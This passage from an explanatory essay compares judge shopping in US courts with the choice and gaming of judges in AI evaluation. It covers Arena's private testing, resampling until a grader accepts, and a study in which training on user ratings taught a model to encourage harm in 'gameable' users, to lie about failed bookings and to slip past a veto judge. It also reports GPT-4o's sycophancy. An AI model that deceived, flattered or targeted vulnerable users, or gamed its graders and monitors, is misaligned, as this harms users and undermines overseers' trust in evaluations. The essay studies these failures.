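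An AI model read summaries of the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A second reading can correct a misreading, but expectations and priorities are more likely to last. An advocate that learned a reviewer's expectations and priorities could write proposals to suit that reviewer.

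Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people could say whether a reply made sense in a conversation but struggled to rank one sensible reply above another. The paper concludes that forcing such a choice adds noise and lowers agreement. RLHF usually requires raters to choose between replies, and as models improve, more of those choices will be between two sensible ones.

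### How closely AI judges follow people and one another

AI judges can apply a written rule about as well as people. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, did classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave 13 language models the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models disagreed mostly about texts that the students also disagreed about, and clearer instructions raised agreement among both people and models.

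*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) similarly found that two AI judges each matched about 82% of 320 human labels, and that both did worst on the question where the human annotators agreed least. Much disagreement therefore seems to come from borderline items and vague instructions. Changing judges could help an advocate a lot in a borderline case but may make little difference in a clear-cut one.

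Agreement is lower on questions of taste. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs in TASTE. The other models were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Models also differ from one another. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tested models on 80 pairs of research directions and classed each model's choice as aligned, divergent or unstable. On average, two models received the same label 61.9% of the time.

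AI judges have more trouble than people recognizing flattery. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of human annotators decided whether replies broke various rules of good conduct. The two annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a reply's praise went beyond what the user's message warranted. AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all agreed with the humans much less often. The comparison used only 20 replies, but a developer trying to prevent sycophancy would especially want an AI judge to catch this error.

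Automated verdicts can agree with one another and still differ from a person's. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used AI judges to sort responses into types such as compliance, refusal and safe help. Verdicts from different judging prompts agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.747. A human rater also labelled 105 of the responses. The automated labels matched 35 of the 38 that the rater called compliance, but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. Because there was only one rater, it is hard to know which labels were right for the other 22.

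TASTE provides a clearer example of a bias that AI judges share. Human and AI judges were instructed not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question. When both proposals answered the same question, the AI judges still based their explanations mainly on that criterion 42% of the time. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in only 31% of such comparisons. Its accuracy rose to 47% when Baig and colleagues hid the question, and five leading models improved by 17 percentage points on average. There were only 18 such pairs, but if the result holds more widely, an advocate could persuade many AI judges at once by sticking closely to the question, even if this made the research somewhat worse.

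### Swapping the answers and asking again

The order in which an AI judge reads two answers can affect its verdict. Baig and colleagues asked each model for the probability that one proposal was better, then swapped the proposals and asked again. They also repeated the question without swapping, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The table shows the average change in percentage points for five of the 19 models.

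| AI judge | Order swapped | Same order, asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 |

Swapping the order made no visible difference to Fable 5, whose answers changed by the same small amount either way. Opus 4.6 gave steady answers when the order stayed the same but changed them considerably after a swap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers varied so much from one run to the next that swapping the order added relatively little. These figures do not measure how often the winner changed, since a move from 45% to 55% reverses the verdict but a larger move from 70% to 95% does not.

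An advocate can use the order effect only if it knows or controls where its answer will appear. Asking the judge again would help it far more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Fable 5. Models that changed less when the order was swapped also tended to match the researchers more often, but Claude Opus 5 changed by only 7 points and still scored 51% on the benchmark.

### Which kinds of noise researchers have measured

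The studies measure different things, so their percentages do not form a ranking of courts, raters and AI judges. Sorting them by kind of noise shows where the evidence is thin:

| | Level noise | Stable pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judges | 2.4 years in the 1981 study; gaps of up to 90 points in TRAC's data | Up to 2.4 years in the 1981 study, with occasion noise mixed in | No separate figure |
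| Human raters | No separate figure | Lasting differences behind perhaps 44% of disagreements in TASTE | 44 contradictions in PRISM, but no overall rate |
| AI judges | No separate figure | Clear differences between models, not separated from leniency | Average changes of 3 to 19 points in TASTE |
| Reward models | No figure | No figure | Practically none for identical text |

The evidence is best on how much court judges differ in leniency, because court records give each judge's average, and on how much an AI judge's verdicts vary when it is asked again, because repeating the question costs little. For human raters, even basic measurements are missing, since none of these studies had a group of RLHF raters compare the same pairs of answers several times. Without such repeated comparisons, a developer cannot tell how much of the disagreement in its data an advocate could learn to predict.

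The largest gap in the evidence is on reward models. Two reward models can prefer different answers if developers trained them on different raters' judgments or started from different language models. None of these studies ran two reward models on the same answers, so they don't estimate how often replacing one with another would change the winner.

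## Choosing the judge and trying again, in court and in AI evaluation

An asylum applicant in San Francisco cannot choose between the court's strictest judge and its most generous one, because the court assigns cases at random. But between late 2018 and July 2022, a patent owner could get federal judge Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, by filing suit in Waco, Texas. He was the only judge at the Waco courthouse, and every civil case filed there went to him.

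Waco has few technology companies, but a patent owner can sue a company in any federal district where it has a regular place of business, and the Western District of Texas includes Austin and San Antonio as well as Waco. A plaintiff could therefore file in Waco against a company with an office anywhere in the district. In the year before Albright arrived, Waco received about three patent suits a quarter. Over the next three years, the district received about 140 a quarter, nearly all of them assigned to Albright. In 2021, one in four patent suits in the United States was filed in Waco.

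On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new patent suits filed in Waco be assigned at random among the district's twelve judges. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) used the order as a natural experiment in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* Plaintiffs could still file in Waco under the same patent law, but they could no longer count on getting Albright. His share of new cases fell from 100% to a monthly average of 11%, and filings in the district fell from 76 a month to 22, a drop of about 71%.

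Patent suits might have become rarer everywhere at the same time, so Ganglmair and colleagues compared the change in Western Texas with the change in other courts over the same months, using a sample of 79 districts. The fall of 54 cases a month is relative to those other courts. They also combined the ten next most popular patent courts into an artificial court whose filings had tracked those of Western Texas before the order. Its filings stayed roughly level afterwards, and the gap between the two implies that filings in Western Texas fell by about 68%.

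The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. One prolific plaintiff filed a burst of suits in June 2022, and leaving out its cases reduces the estimated fall from 54 to 48 suits a month. Suits over a patent that one of the judges was already considering continued to go to that judge, so the study excludes them. The paper explains how it identified these suits for the period after the order, but not for the period before it. If the earlier average of 76 still includes them, the estimated 71% fall is too high.

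### Which plaintiffs left

After the order, most of the plaintiffs who had been filing in Waco stopped, and those who stayed filed fewer suits. About 80% of the earlier suits came from companies that specialize in enforcing patents. Their filings fell by about 72%, almost the same as the overall drop, so they were no more likely than other plaintiffs to leave.

The patents in dispute changed more. The average patent in a Waco suit belonged to a family of 7.5 related patents before the order and 5.3 after it. Owners tend to build large families around inventions they consider valuable. Patents in the later suits had also needed fewer extra rounds of examination at the patent office, which Ganglmair and colleagues treat as a sign that a patent is harder to overturn. They conclude that owners of valuable but vulnerable patents were especially likely to leave, although several of their other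 measures of value and strength showed no clear difference.

Their model of the plaintiff's decision explains why such owners would care most about the judge. A patent owner who sues and loses may also lose the patent, and with it future income from licences. If Albright's court makes that less likely, the plaintiff can hold out for a better settlement:

value of having Albright = ½ × chance of losing × income at risk × reduction in the risk of losing the patent

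The ½ reflects the model's assumption that each side is equally likely to name the settlement terms. In the paper's illustration, the plaintiff has an even chance of losing, the income at risk is twice the award at stake, and Albright lowers the risk of losing the patent after a defeat from 1/4 to 1/8. The result is ½ × ½ × 2 × 1/8, or about 6% of the award. If the chance of getting Albright is only one in ten, the expected gain falls to about 0.6%, and a slightly better opportunity in another court outweighs it. An owner whose patent nobody could overturn would gain nothing from Albright in this model.

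Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear rise in filings elsewhere by the plaintiffs who left, which suggests that many suits disappeared, but their data end in October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that patent plaintiffs have since moved to another federal court in Texas and flooded it with cases. An earlier study by Helmers and Love estimated that about two thirds of the suits Albright attracted would otherwise have gone to other courts, and that the rest were filed only because plaintiffs could choose him.

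### Why they had wanted Albright

Before the order, comparing Albright's cases with other judges' cases would have shown little, because plaintiffs had picked him for particular kinds of suit. Random assignment removed that problem. Of 198 new cases, 34 went to Albright and 164 to other judges. (That is 17%, while the 11% is an average of his monthly shares.)

Albright scheduled trials an average of 212 days earlier than his colleagues, though only 27 of the 198 cases had a trial date, and these were planned dates. Early dates help patent owners indirectly. A company accused of infringement can ask a board at the patent office to reconsider the patent, but the board needs about 18 months and often declines if a trial will come first. Albright's standard timetable put the trial at about 18 months. Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026) reports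 that in September 2025 the district had 129 civil cases pending for three years or more, and 70% of them were Albright's.

The other findings are weaker. Lawyers believed that Albright rarely paused a case for the patent office and rarely ruled that an invention was of a kind nobody can patent, which would give defendants less reason to ask him to do either. None of the defendants in his 34 cases made either request, while the rates before the other judges were 1.8% and 2.4%. Ganglmair and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but those rates come from only three and four requests. If defendants before Albright had been just as willing to ask, there would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing neither request in 34 cases.

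Cases before Albright settled about as often as the others (85% versus 87%), and the terms of settlements are usually secret. So the study shows that plaintiffs strongly preferred Albright and that he offered them a faster schedule, but it does not show that he decided cases in their favour more often. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, argues that plaintiffs typically choose judges for favourable procedures as well as for the judges' views.

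The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave financial support to Helmers and Love. Technology companies are often sued over patents, so the group has an interest in the subject. The paper does not say whether the group's money paid for the data work. The German Research Foundation supported Ganglmair.

### How courts compete for cases

Albright sought patent cases. He gave interviews and speeches about his interest in patent law, and a local newspaper reported in 2019 that he wanted his courtroom to become a centre for patent suits. The plaintiff chooses where to file, so a judge who wants more cases has to attract plaintiffs. Defendants can ask for a transfer, but Albright had a reputation for refusing, and an appeals court reversed several of his refusals.

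Supporters of this kind of competition argue that it widens access to the courts and improves the service litigants receive, as Narechania, Kisch and Scoville note in an article on forum crowding. A Waco patent lawyer said in IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) that Albright had worked effectively with all parties. Narechania and colleagues ask whether judges busy with a rush of patent suits make more mistakes in the cases of people who had no choice of court.

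### Choosing a court as ordinary advocacy

The law often allows a suit in more than one place. Because lawyers have a duty to their clients, a lawyer who ignored a better court without good reason would be serving the client badly. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* begins with "Every litigant forum shops" and calls the practice an accepted strategy. Defendants do it too, for example by moving a case from a state court to a federal one.

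Choosing one judge is harder to defend than choosing a court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compares choosing a court that assigns judges at random to striking some jurors from a randomly selected pool, and compares choosing a particular judge to placing jurors on the panel. A plaintiff who files in a friendly court improves the odds but may still draw an unfriendly judge.

A plaintiff can gain from choosing the judge even when all the judges are fair. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, two fair judges who both apply the law can still reach different answers because the law is complicated. A plaintiff who chooses between them gets to settle every doubtful point in advance, and the defendant does not. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* proposes giving both sides some ability to choose the judge as a remedy.

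### The 2024 policy and its results so far

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted a policy that suits seeking to block or compel government action should be assigned at random across the whole district. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that plaintiffs had been able to pick a judge by filing in a division where only one judge sits. Albright's patent cases had helped start the inquiry, but the policy doesn't cover patent suits between companies. The July 2022 order dealt with those suits, but only in Western Texas.

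Federal district courts set their own assignment rules, and the policy does not bind them. The chief judge of the Southern District of Texas told the ABA Journal, in *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*, that the accompanying guidance made clear the policy was "not a mandate". The Northern District of Texas declined to adopt the policy the same month.

The Northern District still assigned cases by division in September 2026, and some divisions had only one judge, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Conservative groups have long filed there, and the Justice Department increasingly does too. The Dallas Division assigns cases at random. Under the court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), ten judges share the civil cases filed in Dallas, and O'Connor receives 5% of them. But a plaintiff who can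 file in a single-judge division instead can avoid the random draw.

Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. They report in their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both choose favourable courts but only conservatives choose individual judges. The Brennan Center attributes the difference partly to opportunity, since most single-judge divisions currently have conservative judges. The Klermans find, on the limited evidence so far, that the 2024 policy has not worked, and they recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance.

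Congress could require random assignment. A 2023 bill would have limited the chance of getting any particular judge to 25%. A Senate Republican has since introduced another bill, but Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reports that court observers do not expect it to change much.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers have a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, see how they score and decide which one to release.

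In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and collected a further sample to identify private entries. Meta tested 27 private models shortly before releasing Llama 4 in spring 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The leaderboard showed only the scores of models that became public. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

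A model's score depends partly on who happens to vote and what they ask, so the best of many entries will usually have been lucky. To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer with many entries can exploit this noise. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

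The larger figures in the paper are less reliable. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

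The disagreement is partly about which gains count as a distortion. Arena's 11-point figure covers only gains from luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap slightly, so it isn't clear how much of the gap was real.

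A model may also have a real advantage with voters because it suits their tastes, rather than because its answers are better. If most voters share those tastes, more votes would not remove the advantage. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 that Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to add the version that Meta had released for download (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

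Private testing also gives a developer information about the judges. When Singh and colleagues went from one private entry to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the data would help with human voters.

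The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test many models. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, in 2025.

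### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every model a developer enters, including private ones, and to limit the number of private entries, for example to three at a time. They also asked for fairer rules on how often each model appears and on which models Arena retires. Arena replied with a narrower offer to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

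A broader but less exact rule followed in September 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that a developer tests anonymously and later releases now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes", with no number specified. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately, and do not require them to publish the scores of models they never release. For a model that is already public, testing continues until Arena has a stable score to publish.

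New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck, but readers can't learn from them whether a developer entered one model or thirty. Willison had criticized Arena's first response to the paper, arguing that hiding the other scores rewards developers for gaming the system and conceals how well they usually do. The court in Waco stopped plaintiffs from choosing their judge, whereas Arena still lets developers pick their highest-scoring model and then measures it again.

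### Choosing an AI judge and asking until it approves

The choice of judge can also change a ranking even when the models' behaviour stays the same. One of Arena's newer leaderboards scores AI agents on how reliably they issue commands to a computer. Until October 2026, simple rules decided whether a command had failed because of the agent's mistake. Arena then gave that decision to an AI judge and changed the scoring formula at the same time. Many models moved in the ranking, but the announcement doesn't show how much of that was due to the new judge. Arena gave accuracy as its reason, and the old rules had counted some correct tests as failures.

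A developer could make the same kind of change for a worse reason. It could grade its model with three AI judges, or on ten benchmarks, and advertise the most flattering result. The spread between judges in the MÖVE benchmark suggests that AI judges differ enough to make this worthwhile. Outsiders would find it hard to detect because they can't see unpublished scores. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private models only because those models were answering the public's questions on an open website. Outsiders can't observe tests inside a company this way, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

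Developers can also have a model generate answers until a grader accepts one. This is reasonable when the grader is accurate, such as a thorough set of tests for code. With a less accurate grader, it becomes a way to find the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty, a model that produces only bad answers will get one accepted after about twenty attempts on average. Unless developers record the number of attempts, that answer will look the same as one accepted on the first try.

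In all these cases, a person or company makes the choice. Meta decided which model to release, Arena decided which judge to use, and a programmer decides when the loop stops. The models only produced answers. A model would be choosing its own judge if, for example, an agent could send its work to several graders and picked the most lenient, or if it kept resubmitting the same work on its own initiative until one approved.

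None of the studies described here let a model choose its judge, so they don't show whether models would choose lenient ones. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 acted on what they believed a grader rewarded, which is one of the abilities needed to choose a lenient judge, but the model had no say in who graded it. A direct test would offer an agent two graders, one more lenient than the other, and switch which one is lenient from run to run. The graders would need to be equally fast and give equally clear feedback, because an agent might otherwise prefer the lenient one for its speed or clarity.

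## Tailoring the case to one judge or one user

Random assignment stops a lawyer from choosing the judge, but she soon learns the judge's name and can write for that person. Lawyers used to learn a judge's preferences by asking around. In *From War Stories to Judge Analytics*, Judge Schlegel recalls phoning friends to find out whether a judge liked short arguments or long discussions of precedent. Firms can now feed thousands of court orders into software that sorts them by outcome, type of request and reasoning, and profiles the judge.

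Such products, known as judge analytics, record how often a judge grants a particular request, how long rulings take, and which courts and earlier cases the judge tends to cite, according to *Data in the Court* (2022), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice. Citations reveal more about a judge's taste than grant rates do, since grant rates mostly reflect leniency. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi gives the example of a judge who finds one appeals court's decisions persuasive in intellectual property disputes. A lawyer who knows this can build the brief around that court's cases. Ambrogi also points out that a judge with long experience of trademark law does not want a lecture on it. Tailoring the brief to that judge saves the judge time and does no obvious harm.

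The data on judges are rough. When law librarians asked several products how many patent cases one firm had handled before one Delaware judge, no two gave the same answer. Court records contain typing errors and wrong case codes, and vendors buy different parts of them. Even an accurate rate doesn't account for how strong the cases were. Two lawyers at Orrick, a firm that gives these reports to its litigation teams, told The Practice that strategy rarely depends on the figures, which are most useful for timing. France banned judge analytics in 2019, citing privacy and the risk of undue pressure on judges.

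Vendors make bolder claims. *From Favorites to Foresight*, a blog post by the judge analytics company Trellis, quotes a founder of another vendor, Premonition, as saying that "every judge has their favorites". Premonition's founders believe that a lawyer's past win rate before a judge is the best predictor of the next result. But winning streaks are weak evidence of favouritism. If every lawyer had an even chance in every case, about one in 32 lawyers with five cases before a judge would win all five by chance. A lawyer may also win repeatedly because clients bring her strong cases.

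### Does knowing the judge change the verdict?

The Practice does not compare similar cases argued with and without analytics. The best independent evidence concerns lawyers who know a judge personally. US Supreme Court justices employ young lawyers as clerks, usually for a year, and some later argue cases before the Court. *Law Firms Pay Supreme Court Clerks $400,000 Bonuses. What Are They Buying?*, a newspaper story, describes a study that the political scientist Ryan Black co-wrote. Former clerks had about a 73% chance of winning the vote of the justice they had worked for, compared with about 57% otherwise. They had no advantage with most other justices.

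General skill should have helped with all nine justices, so this pattern suggests that the clerks' knowledge of one justice mattered. But a justice may also trust or like a former clerk, which would help even if the clerk argued like everyone else. Clients may also hire a justice's former clerk when they already think they can win that justice's vote. Other researchers, using different cases and controls, found that former clerks did somewhat better with the remaining justices too, so skill may explain part of the advantage. Gaining one justice's vote changes the result only in close cases.

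Polishing a brief's prose may achieve less than tailoring it to the judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome* discusses a study by Adam Feldman and Pamela Corley, which suggests that the writing quality of Supreme Court briefs matters less than many lawyers assume. But the study was about good writing in general, and a well-written brief may not suit the judge who reads it.

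### Training a model on users who reward harm

A language model can tailor its replies if the conversation reveals something about the person who will rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings would teach a model to do this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on conversations with simulated users.

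A second language model played each user and scored the replies from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The top-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated model until the scores stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote nearly 130,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.

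There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as stealing or taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | An apparently successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | To lie about success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
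| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medicine from her pharmacy and sell it. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory closely.

It is not very surprising that the model learned to give such replies, since the simulated users rewarded them. A more informative experiment used a mixed population in the therapy conversations. Most users now rated responsible advice higher, while a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", still rated encouragement higher. A short profile before each conversation described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as making their own decisions.

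Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave normally with everyone else. In another example, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a model from a similar run, with 10% gameable users, whether to take a small hit to get through the week. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When the researchers instead described him as willing to consider other ways of handling stress, the model answered the same message with a warning about relapse.

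### How a model can profit from 2% of its judges

Some invented ratings show why training can produce this behaviour. Suppose that 98 users in 100 give responsible advice 8 points and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two give responsible advice 3 points and encouragement 9. The average ratings are then:

- always responsible: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
- always encouraging: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
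- matched to the user: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

A model that cannot tell users apart should always give responsible advice, but one that can tell them apart earns 0.12 points more by treating them differently. That gain would be hard to notice in a company's average ratings, even though the harm to the two users could be severe.

Tailoring a reply to the user relies on stable pattern noise. The two groups of users consistently react to the same reply in opposite ways, as the judges Adams and Baker did to the same robbers. A lawyer knows who the judge is, but the model has to infer from the conversation which group the user belongs to.

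Williams and colleagues tested how obvious the clues had to be, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make a model more careful. In another version, there were no profiles and the opening messages revealed little about the user. The model struggled to target gameable users when it had only one reply, but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns.

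In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Classifying users as gameable when the model behaved harmfully, and as not gameable otherwise, would be correct about 78% of the time.

That accuracy is useful when half of all users are gameable, but not when 2% are. In a population of 1,000 with 20 gameable users, the same rates would lead the model to target 15 of the 20 and 196 of the other 980. Only about 7% of its targets would be gameable, and the low ratings from the rest would outweigh the gain from those 15. Targeting a very small group therefore requires clear clues. The profiles in the 2% experiment contained such clues, and a chatbot's stored notes about a user might too.

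### Why a second judge did not solve the problem

One safeguard is to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones. They tried a general question about harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm score. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

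In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from falsely telling users that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This still avoided the low rating that came from admitting an error, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognize it as deceptive, even though it had been told that users could not see the failed booking. In effect, the model now had two judges, and training favoured replies that pleased the user and passed the veto.

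In the therapy and politics conversations, the veto did remove most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. So even a filter that judges each example correctly may not prevent this if the highest-rated examples that pass it all lean the same way.

Adding ordinary safety examples also did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. Those tests did not include the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

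The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose which replies those users would reward. The models were small by current standards, although the harmful behaviours also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models until ratings levelled off and then examined the highest-rated version, so a developer who stopped earlier might see less harm. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and that a few exploitable users are enough to produce it. It is still uncertain whether vulnerable people reward harmful replies so consistently, and whether they rate replies often enough for a model to learn from them.

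### What happened with GPT-4o

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The release began on April 24, 2025, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

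OpenAI said the clicks were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its routine tests had looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the company had preferred this version because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. Return visits are also a kind of favourable verdict, and they do not depend on whether the advice was good.

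The episode is only weak evidence of tailoring, because OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. The company said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that no single personality could suit 500 million weekly users, so it would offer more personalization. Personalization could help someone who wants blunt criticism to get it, but it also gives the model more information about the person judging it.

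### What models do with profiles and memories

Several studies have since examined how such information affects released models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for invented people to send. Most of the messages called for correction or at least some pushback. They sent each message to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the person. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user seemed to be, not just to the presence of a profile.

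All 14 models agreed more often when they had the right profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The models also responded to clues in the message itself. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from people who seemed open to it. The models may therefore be less likely to correct the people who most need it.

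Results from real conversations are similar but less uniform. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 questions each. They asked models for advice on personal conflicts and checked whether the advice mentioned any fault of the user's. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the increase was not due to tailoring.

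A separate test on political topics isolates tailoring better. The students rated how closely explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views, as one would expect if it was adapting to a particular reader.

Tailoring may affect tone more than substance. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal information made most of the nine models tested more comforting and more deferential about moral conflicts, but did not consistently change whom they blamed. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that some models stopped admitting the user's fault, but the two studies used different models and measures, so both results may hold.

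How a product stores its memories can matter more than whether it has them. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

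| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0's notes on the moral conversations averaged only 47 tokens but had far more influence than the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the notes kept the user's belief and dropped the assistant's objections. In a related test, Mem0's rate hardly changed when the assistant had argued back, but fell from 42% to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake. When a user's stored belief was correct, it often led a previously wrong model to the right answer. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange reduced the problem.

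None of these studies shows that training on users' ratings caused the behaviour. A model might instead treat a note about the user's beliefs as an instruction. But the results show that released models can use personal information in the way Williams and colleagues feared, and that ordinary products give them that information.

### Why paid raters are harder to target

A paid rater usually judges answers to a prompt that someone else wrote. The model receives the prompt but no information about the rater, so it can learn only what works on average across raters, as Williams and colleagues point out. It is like the earlier advocate who had to guess between two judges with opposite tastes. A rater's age and politics barely predicted consistency, and knowing them would help the model only if they revealed the rater's taste.

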